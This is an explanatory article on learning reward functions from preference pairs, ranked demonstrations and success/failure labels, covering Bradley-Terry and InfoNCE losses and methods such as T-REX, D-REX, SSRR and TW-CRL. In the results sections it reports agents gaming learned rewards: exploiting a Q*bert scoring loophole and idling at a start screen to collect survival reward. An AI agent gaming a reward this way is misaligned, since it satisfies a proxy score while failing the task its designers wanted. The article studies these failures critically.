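# Training reward models with contrastive losses on good and bad trajectories

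## Reward models, preference labels and contrastive losses

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody can write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a hand-written formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what its writer wanted. Developers can instead use a reward model, a learned function that is nowadays usually a neural network. It takes a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, or for a language model the tokens of one response) and returns a number. Developers fit the reward model to judgements of behaviour,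 then train the policy on its scores.

Reward models are usually trained on preference labels, which are judgements that one of two trajectories is better than the other. Raters find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two responses.

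Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. The policy acted in its environment. A program cut one- to two-second clips from the recordings and showed them in pairs to a contractor, who picked the better clip, called them equal or said they could not be compared. A third process kept refitting the reward network to all the comparisons so far. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. Language-model developers later adopted the design under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a model that can follow questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward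 model's scores. Those scores are at best a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised hard against them can drift away from that goal.

### Too few pairs, or one label for a long run

People call preference data sparse for two different reasons.

One problem in training reward models is a shortage of labelled pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modelling with the public arena where people vote between the answers of rival chatbots. The arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model was compared over 26,000 times on average. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once. N responses therefore yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can learn from fewer comparisons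 because it computes the score from features of the response, so one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that under smoothness assumptions such estimates converge on the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. How much one comparison improves the other scores depends on the features and on which responses the data cover.

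The other reason is that a single label may have to cover a very long trajectory. Christiano and colleagues model the reward of a clip as the sum of the rewards of its steps, so a person's choice between two clips gives information only about their sums. This matters little for a second or two of video. But in a thousand-step episode, any redistribution of reward among the steps that keeps both totals the same fits the label equally well, so the label doesn't show whether the robot went wrong at step 30 or step 900. They therefore used short clips, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time.

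Logs of past attempts often contain many successes and failures, so contrasting the two eases the shortage of pairs with little extra effort. The contrast alone does not show where a failed attempt went wrong, because success or failure is still a single label for the whole trajectory.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard way to turn pairs into scores goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It resembles the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If trajectories A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

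$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for one labelled pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-),$$

with $r^+$ for the better trajectory and $r^-$ for the worse.

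Suppose the better trajectory scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Each training step pushes the better score up and the worse score down in proportion to 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.31 for this pair but only 0.02 when the gap is 4, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the model.

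Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the gap is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37. Lambert states the general rule in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could therefore score all answers to one question around 40 and all answers to another around −3 without increasing its loss. Training on pairs from the same task determines the order of the trajectories and the differences between their scores, but not the absolute level of the scores.

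The arbitrary level of a reward model's scores matters when they are used for anything besides ranking answers to one prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model's scores have a different level. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the level near zero. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to a mean of zero for the same reason. The level also matters in robotics and control, where a constant added to the reward of every step cancels when comparing two clips of equal length. It doesn't cancel in an environment where episodes end at different times, so the policy gains by prolonging the episode or ending it early, depending on the constant's sign.

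Without an absolute level, the scores also don't distinguish a good answer from the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring. As N rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable picks more than doubled. Rho and Lee therefore let annotators reject every candidate. The score of a response then becomes the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything, so responses that score above zero are acceptable for that prompt. On film-review sentiment data, a version of the sampler using this threshold as a guardrail cut the failures by 70%. Comparing answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, though a constant added to every score would remain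 undetermined.

Score differences also need careful interpretation. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% preference because the model assumes noisy judges, whose errors follow a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. Pairs in which a success always beats a failure contain no such noise. If the two groups never overlap, a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, so the final gap depends more on training length and regularisation strength than on any difference in quality. Christiano and colleagues guarded against overconfidence by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of several responses, as Sun and colleagues stress. But reinforcement learning maximises an average of scores, so the sizes of the gaps determine which risks are worth taking.

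### Two general contrastive forms

A contrastive loss trains a model to separate positive examples from negative ones. The simpler form is binary classification. Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the scores of a positive and a negative example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bin} = -\log \sigma(s^+) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(s^-)\big).$$

Each example contributes its own term, so the data need no pairing. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 the loss is 1.18. Add 5 to both and it jumps to 5.41, because the negative example now looks like a near-certain positive. This form does fix a level. Outcome reward models for mathematics use it: Lambert describes how developers train a prediction at every token of a solution, with the correctness of the final answer as the target throughout. (His own definition of a contrastive loss is narrower, and covers only losses that compare two or more examples with each other.)

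InfoNCE, the other form, sets one positive against K negatives at once. In the notation of *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021), slightly simplified,

$$\mathcal{L}_K = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s^-_k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from the whole group. If the positive scores 1.2 and three negatives score 1.0, 0.4 and −0.5, the positive's share of the probability is 0.41 and the loss is 0.90. The loss pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share. The negatives' shares are 0.33, 0.18 and 0.07, so the highest-scoring negative gets most of the correction. With a single negative, dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s^+}$ gives exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

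Both forms have drawbacks. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed them as methods for estimating the probability of a label given an input. The ranking form, which is InfoNCE with a correction for how the negatives were sampled, recovers the right probabilities even when every input has its own unknown normalising constant. The classification form does so only if that constant is the same for all inputs, or if the scoring function is flexible enough to absorb it. Something similar holds for rewards. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers must score answers to easy and hard problems on one scale, so it has to represent difficulty. If a model is instead trained to rank attempts at the same problem, the difficulty cancels out, but the loss doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores.

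*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE and derived the scores that minimise it. At the optimum, $e^s$ is proportional to the example's probability among the positives divided by its probability among the negatives. When the positives are good trajectories and the negatives are bad ones, any feature more common among the good ones raises the score. This includes nuisance features, which differ between the two groups without making a trajectory good. For example, if the successful recordings of a robot happen to come from a brighter room, the reward model gives brighter scenes a higher reward.

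A small experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of negatives matters. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on recorded speech, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from the network's internal vectors. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the network can reject many negatives from different speakers by voice alone, without representing the speech sounds.

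### Contrast on scores and contrast on representations

In a reward model these losses can act in two places. A score-level contrast applies to the reward numbers themselves, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. A representation-level contrast applies to the vectors inside the network, from which a last layer computes the score. There the number in the exponent is a similarity between vectors. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) gives the loss for one anchor example $z^a$, a related positive $z^+$ and k unrelated negatives $z^-_j$ as

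$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big[\langle \phi(z^a),\, \phi(z^-_j) - \phi(z^+)\rangle / \tau\big]\Big).$$

Here φ maps an example to its vector, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. Training moves the anchor's vector towards the positive's and away from the negatives'.

Such a loss affects the reward indirectly. It can gather good trajectories in one region of the vector space and bad ones in another without settling which region should score higher, so another signal has to determine that. For example, *SIRL* (2023), a robotics method, learns an embedding of trajectories from similarity judgements, then fits a reward on top of it with ordinary preference labels and the Bradley-Terry loss. A well-organised embedding reduces how much the reward must learn from scarce labels. But if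 the embedding stays fixed, the reward can't use any distinction that the embedding has discarded.

The Bradley-Terry loss is InfoNCE with one negative, so preference-trained reward models have always been contrastive. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes the preference objective as having "a sort of contrastive flavor", and Lambert calls it a contrastive loss. Researchers who propose a contrastive reward loss at the score level are therefore often using an existing formula with a new source of pairs.

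Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy itself with similar losses, without a separate reward model. The cases below concern learned reward functions, which are separate from the policy and can score the behaviour of any system.

### Pairs that need no new human comparison

The most direct way to rank trajectories as good or bad is by the outcome of the task. The medical method in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) sorts treatment records this way. The positive set contains expert trajectories and those of patients who remained free of shock, and the negative set contains those of patients who went into shock. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares every positive trajectory with every negative one, with a weight for each trajectory. For example, 40 positive and 60 negative trajectories would give 2,400 pairs.

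These pairs provide much less information than 2,400 independent judgements, because each trajectory appears in dozens of them. InstructGPT, an early RLHF language model, had a mild version of this problem. Lambert recounts that its developers had people rank four to nine responses per prompt, and the reward model overfitted when the resulting pairs were shuffled into the dataset as if they were independent. The developers instead kept the pairs from each prompt together in a batch and averaged over them. Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of behaviour. A patient's outcome depends on how ill they were on arrival as well as on the treatment, so a loss based only on outcomes can favour a treatment because healthier people received it.

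Other sources of labels rely on an assumption about quality instead of the outcome. A person can rank a few demonstrations once, and the ranking gives an order for every pair of them. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a shortcut from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who assumed that every human demonstration was better than every agent trajectory. This assumption holds early in training but fails once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. Researchers can also add random actions to a competent policy and assume that more noise makes behaviour worse. They can create negatives by altering a recording of a success, for instance by playing part of it backwards. Or they can keep the recording and change the instruction, so that a video of a robot successfully opening a drawer becomes a negative for "close the drawer".

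These constructions differ in how hard the chosen and rejected responses are to tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing subtle about truthfulness. How the pairs are constructed matters even for ordinary preference data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines a common method, which pairs the best of N sampled responses with either a random one of the others or the worst, and analyzes what reward function each version induces under the same Bradley-Terry loss.

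With human judges, a wide gap in quality between two responses can make the preference label more reliable. Assuming that judges err less when the true difference is larger, Sun and colleagues calculate that the share of correct labels rises from about 67% to 84% when the variance in response quality grows tenfold. However, their convergence result shows that reward differences are easiest to estimate from pairs that are fairly close together. If a sound automatic check of the outcome supplies the labels, they are as reliable for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt, so the main argument for wide gaps no longer applies.

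## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

A person who ranks twelve demonstrations from worst to best also provides a preference for each of the 66 pairs. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which learns a reward function from such rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer a reward from demonstrations, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. A policy trained on that reward does about as well as the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator is bad at the task. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others, and a policy trained on it can outperform even the best demonstration.

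### From a dozen recordings to thousands of pairs

T-REX trains a neural network that gives a reward $r(s)$ to every state $s$. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards of its states, and the better trajectory of each pair should have the higher sum. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to these sums:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} r(s)\Big),$$

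where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i. The network needs only the states, so the recordings don't have to include the demonstrator's actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on $r(s)$ without any further human judgement.

Sixty-six pairs are very few for a network that takes raw game images as input. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the recordings into fragments and labelled each pair of fragments according to the ranking of the recordings they came from. For most Atari games they drew 6,000 pairs of fragments, each 50 to 100 observations long. For simulated robots they drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step fragments from sets of 9 to 40 recordings. This trains the network on many more combinations of states but adds no new judgements, because the 6,000 Atari pairs all take their labels from the same 66 comparisons, at about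 90 pairs per comparison.

A pair of fragments can also carry the wrong label. If one game of Breakout ends with 32 points and another with 14, a fragment of the better game might show the player missing the ball while a fragment of the worse game shows three bricks being cleared. The label still marks the missed ball as better. Errors are especially likely when a fragment from late in a poor game is paired with one from early in a good game. For Atari, Brown and colleagues excluded those pairs by requiring the fragment from the better game to start no earlier than the other, which improved the results. However, this rule links the label to elapsed time, so the network can lower its loss by rewarding anything that changes as a game goes on. Brown and colleagues considered this useful because it encourages a reward that rises with progress. In the racing game Enduro, policies trained from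 short fragments scored no points, so Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of whole recordings with most of the frames dropped.

### Results against the best demonstration

The demonstrations in the main experiments came from partly trained agents saved at different stages, and were ranked by their true game scores. Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them. They also had crowd workers compare the same Atari recordings, collected six judgements per pair, and used the most common answer as the label. The table gives average game scores for the best of three training runs.

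| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

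T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking, and in five with crowdsourced labels. But a high game score doesn't always mean the reward model learned the game. In Q\*bert, the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this behaviour, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. In Pong, every demonstration was a loss, and the reward model gave higher rewards to longer games instead of to winning. Game length was probably a nuisance feature, since a weak player who loses more slowly ranks higher.

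The policy scored nothing in Hero, which requires finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. Brown and colleagues found the same weakness when they used recordings of human beginners. T-REX beat the best human in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best human scored 1,360. *SPLASH!* (2025), which proposes a method for long tasks, suggests this is partly because different sections of a long game aren't comparable. If so, cutting more fragments from the recordings won't help.

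The simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. On HalfCheetah, T-REX learned from the nine worst demonstrations, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, and its policy covered 46.9. With 24 demonstrations, the best covered 89.9 and the policy covered 143.4, compared with 199.1 for an agent trained on the true reward. On the four-legged Ant, however, the best of 40 demonstrations covered 54.6 and the policy covered only 7.3.

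Brown and colleagues compared T-REX, which used 66 comparisons from a ranking, with the Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues, which combined four to seven demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels collected during policy training. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both systems played and lower in four. The comparison is poorly controlled because the demonstrations in the other system were 38 times better on average. It still suggests that a good ranking can save thousands of labels in some games, though Ibarz and colleagues' system won at Pong and scored 35,000 in Hero.

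The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs labeled wrongly. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the ranking with the order in which the learning agent had produced the recordings, assuming that it improved with practice. The resulting policies did about as well on most of the robot datasets.

### Why a ranking rules out the all-zero reward

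A follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), examined why rankings help. Suppose the only evidence is one expert demonstration, and the reward function has to make the expert optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every policy then earns zero. A single ranked pair rules it out, since the better trajectory must have a strictly higher total reward. The all-zero reward gives the correct ranking of every pair a probability of ½, for a loss of 0.69, and any reward that orders a pair correctly has a lower loss on it. A constant reward of +1 per step fails in the same way if both trajectories are equally long. If they aren't, it ranks the longer one higher.

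A ranking also separates the bad options from each other. Suppose three actions lead to a good outcome, a mediocre one and a disaster, and the expert always chooses the good one. A reward of 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the other two fits the expert's behavior perfectly. But if the good outcome becomes unreachable, this reward gives the policy no reason to avoid the disaster. A reward model trained on a ranking of all three trajectories can learn to score the disaster below the mediocre outcome.

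Brown and colleagues also estimated how quickly rankings narrow down the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each ranked pair rules out every set of weights that would order the pair wrongly. By their estimate, each random, correctly ranked pair would roughly halve the remaining possibilities, so seven pairs would remove 99% of them. This estimate is idealised, because the 66 pairs from twelve recordings overlap heavily and a neural network also has to learn its features.

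Excluding many wrong rewards doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a dataset for a single-decision problem in which every reward function that minimizes T-REX's loss on the rankings leads to a suboptimal choice.

### Noise as a source of ranking

The follow-up paper also introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates ranked trajectories automatically. It first uses behavioural cloning to train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then runs the cloned policy many times at different noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of taking a random action at each step. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise higher and trains a reward model on them with the T-REX loss. For Atari, Brown and colleagues used ten unranked demonstrations and ran the cloned policy 20 times at each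 of five noise levels. This gave 4,000 pairs of trajectories with different noise levels, from which they cut 40,000 pairs of fragments. For the robots, they cloned a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and used 20 noise levels.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise means worse behaviour. A simple calculation supports this. If the clone takes the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions, the expected share of suboptimal actions is about

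$$1 - \beta(1 - \varepsilon).$$

With β = 0.6, the share rises from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The formula counts mistakes without weighting them by severity, and it assumes that β is the same in every state. Brown and colleagues also measured the effect on two robot tasks and seven Atari games, where average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this pattern may not hold in more complex domains.

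Even if the ranking is correct, the noise can introduce nuisance features, such as jerky movement. A reward model can also rank the noisy trajectories correctly and still lead to a policy that fails.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188, and 2,072 on Hopper, where the best demonstration scored 1,168, though an older imitation method reached 2,700 on Hopper. It fell short only on Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points.

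Brown and colleagues also found that the reward model often gave a small positive reward for staying alive. Some policies stayed at the start screen and collected it indefinitely. To prevent this, they added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. These extra negatives use some human knowledge about the task, which the method was meant not to need.

The D-REX paper also trained an agent on a reward of +1 per step, to check whether D-REX had learned more than survival. This agent did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong, and scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing. But it beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games, scoring 5,584 against 2,216 in Beam Rider. In games where survival brings points, beating the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence of a well-learned reward.

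### Learning how performance falls with noise

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, showed what this does to the scores. Take three trajectories with scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from least to most noise. The middle score appears in two terms of the loss:

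$$-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \log\sigma(r_2 - r_3).$$

The first term pushes $r_2$ down and the second pushes it up. They balance when the two gaps are equal, so $r_2 = (r_1 + r_3)/2$. This result doesn't depend on the noise levels, so 0%, 50% and 100% noise give the same scores as 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise hardly affects behaviour.

The theorem assumes each score can vary independently. A real network computes its scores from the states, which look much alike at 0% and 1% noise, so the error will usually be smaller than in this extreme case. Still, Chen and colleagues found that across ten Atari and robot tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, rather than falling in equal steps. The curve's position and steepness depended on the task. On average, such curves explained 99.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

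Their remedy, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), first trains an imitation policy together with a rough reward function. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve $f(\eta)$ to those scores, where η is the noise level. A new reward model then learns to match the curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SSRR} = \Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) - f(\eta)\Big)^2, \quad \text{averaged over trajectories.}$$

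This method replaces the contrastive loss with regression to a numerical target for each bad trajectory. The targets also fix the level of the scores, but any systematic error in the rough reward carries over into the targets. To make the rough reward more reliable, Chen and colleagues exposed it to noisy behaviour during its training.

On three simulated robots, policies trained with SSRR scored on average 87.5% higher than those trained with D-REX. The gain was smallest on HalfCheetah (2,853 against 1,619) and largest on Hopper (3,298 against 1,574). For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five reward models correlated best with the true reward. This selection is impossible in tasks where the true reward is unknown.

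"Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression" (SSRR) credits its gain over D-REX to both the new loss and the better training data. On Hopper, the data mattered most. With D-REX's loss, the correlation with the true reward rose from −0.02 on trajectories from a cloned policy to 0.88 on the new trajectories, and using SSRR's loss as well raised it to 0.94. On Ant, neither change was enough by itself. The correlation was 0.65 with the new loss and old data, 0.20 with the old loss and new data, and 0.97 with both changes.

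Chen and colleagues also had to keep Hopper and Ant episodes running after the robot fell. Otherwise a constant reward of +1 per step would have correlated almost perfectly with the true reward, because the robots that stayed up longest scored highest. They then taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for a policy that only imitated the demonstrations.

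### Ranked rewards for stored data

All these methods train the final policy by letting it act in its environment, where it may reach states absent from the reward model's training data. Offline reinforcement learning avoids new interaction by training the policy on a fixed set of recordings, but it normally needs a reward for every recorded step. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, used T-REX to supply those rewards. They ranked a subset of the recordings, trained a reward model on fragments of that subset, and used the model to label every state in the dataset. They then trained the policy on the labelled data with an algorithm that also penalises departures from the recorded actions.

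Sestini and colleagues tested the method on twelve standard datasets from simulated robots, in four versions that ranked 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the trajectories. Each version's scores across the datasets totaled between 960 and 987, slightly below the 992 that the same algorithm reached with the true reward. Choosing the best version for each dataset raises the total to 1,017. Even without that choice, the result is strong for so little supervision, since 5% of a Hopper dataset was only ten ranked trajectories.

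On some datasets, policies trained with the learned reward scored higher than those trained with the true one. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm estimating future reward more accurately under the learned reward. They also improved performance on one HalfCheetah dataset by rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one. A better policy score therefore doesn't show that the learned reward describes the task more accurately.

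In a 3D city game, the method scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4 and a constant reward 33.1, so this game is a poor test of reward quality. On a harder set of tasks with a robot hand, the method totalled 128 points, compared with 707 for plain imitation. The true reward totalled only 124, so the main obstacle there was the offline algorithm and not the ranking.

Sestini and colleagues ranked the trajectories by their true returns, as Brown and colleagues did in most of their experiments, and had no people rank them. To imitate human error, Sestini and colleagues swapped the positions of 20% of the trajectories, which lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.0 on one HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the city game. Random swaps are a mild test, though, because human raters may share a bias that pushes the whole ranking in one direction.

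*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the same method to language-model agents. It uses the T-REX loss to learn a reward from ranked trajectories of workplace agents, then trains a policy offline.

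## Learning step rewards from successful and failed runs

Rankings of trajectories have to come from a person or a rule. Success or failure labels are often easier to obtain, but each one applies to a whole trajectory. A method that turns these labels into step rewards has to divide responsibility for the outcome among the steps.

### Blame by feature

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) introduced what they believed was the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to use both successes and failures. Brown and colleagues mention an older method, by Grollman and Billard (2011), that learned from failures alone, but a person first had to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. Failures can be easy to collect. For example, learner drivers produce many of them, and a non-expert can fail on purpose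 in a safe simulator.

The 2016 method, IRLF, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how close a robot is to a person. Each feature's weight has two parts. Training adjusts one part until the policy accumulates as much of the feature as the successful demonstrations do. The other part pushes the policy away from the failures:

$$w^F_k = \frac{\mu^\pi_k - \mu^F_k}{\lambda},$$

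where $\mu^\pi_k$ is the policy's average total of feature k, $\mu^F_k$ is the average total in the failed demonstrations, and λ is a constant. Suppose the failed robots came too close to a pedestrian four times per trip and the current policy does so once. With λ = 1 the weight is −3, which drives the policy still further from pedestrians. If both reach the target equally often, that feature gets a failure weight of zero, so the policy isn't punished for what the failed trips did right. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the procedure first finds good weights for the successes and then turns to the failures. It does this by starting with a large λ and shrinking it.

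Shiarlis and colleagues tested IRLF on simulated navigation around a moving obstacle, on data from a real telepresence robot, and on a standard planning problem. It converged faster and generalised better than the same kind of algorithm trained on successes alone, especially when there were few successes. However, someone has to supply the feature that explains the failure. If no feature measures the distance to pedestrians, for example, no choice of weights can penalise the robot for coming too close.

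### Signed labels in TW-CRL

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, use a neural network instead of chosen features and divide the blame by time. TW-CRL (Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning) labels the state at step t with +w(t) if the trajectory succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, where the weight w(t) rises from 0 to 1 over the trajectory. The reward model r(s) then fits these labels by squared error:

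$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{successes}}\sum_t \big(r(s_t) - w(t)\big)^2 + \sum_{\text{failures}}\sum_t \big(r(s_t) + w(t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where N is the total number of states. The loss is contrastive only in the broad sense that it pulls successes and failures towards opposite values. It forms no pairs, and no term compares a success with a failure, so this is ordinary regression on signed labels. As in SSRR, the numerical targets also fix the level of the rewards.

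If the same state occurs in both successes and failures, the best fit is the average of its labels. For example, a state that occurs ten times in successes and thirty times in failures, always with a weight of 0.97, gets a reward of −0.49, even though it comes equally late in both. If it occurred equally often in each, its reward would be zero. The reward therefore depends on the ratio of successes to failures in the data, which changes during training. TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations only, then repeatedly trains a reward model and a policy and adds the policy's new successes and failures to the data. These are mostly failures early on, when the policy is weak.

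None of this requires human comparisons. But some tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, have no clear success, so Li and colleagues call a trajectory successful if its total true reward exceeds a threshold. In those tasks the method needs the true reward, though only to label each trajectory as a success or failure.

### Trap states and the time weight

The time weight comes from an argument about trap states. A trap state is a non-goal state from which every action is certain to lead to another trap state. A robot that has pushed its object off the table is in a trap state, because nothing it does then can complete the task. The environment usually gives no penalty when this happens.

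Li and colleagues estimate the probability that a failed trajectory had already entered a trap by step t. The derivation is in the longer version of the paper, *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that a policy outside the trap has the same chance k of falling in at every step. The probability that it is still free after t steps is $(1-k)^t$. A trajectory that is trapped at step t is still trapped at the last step T, so among trajectories that end in a trap

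$$P(\text{trapped by } t \mid \text{trapped by } T) = \frac{1-(1-k)^t}{1-(1-k)^T}.$$

Li and colleagues then replace the constant k with a chance that grows exponentially, because they found that this suited their environments best:

$$f(t) = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}, \qquad w(t) = 1-\big(1-f(t)\big)^t.$$

The parameter α sets how steeply the chance rises. The denominator of the earlier formula drops out because it is close to 1 for long trajectories. Li and colleagues weight successes the same way, replacing trap states with goal states.

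This substitution isn't quite valid. If the chance changes from step to step, the probability of staying free is $(1-f(1))(1-f(2))\cdots(1-f(t))$. The formula for w(t) instead applies the latest, highest chance to all the earlier steps too. The table shows the effect for a ten-step trajectory with α = 0.5.

| Step | Constant chance of 10% | Growing chance, exact product | TW-CRL's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
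| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Late states get nearly all the blame because of the assumption that the chance of entering a trap grows exponentially, not just because traps exist. If that chance were constant, step 2 would get a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.02. The value of α has to match the task.

### Early mistakes and late penalties

Suppose the robot pushes the object off the table at step 2 of those ten and then waves its arm harmlessly. The state at step 2 gets a label of −0.02, and the state at step 8 gets −0.97. The step that decided the outcome gets almost no penalty, and the largest penalties go to steps that made no difference. The group's project page, *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time*, describes the weighting as a way to focus on "decision points that actually determine outcomes", which is the opposite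 of what happens in this example.

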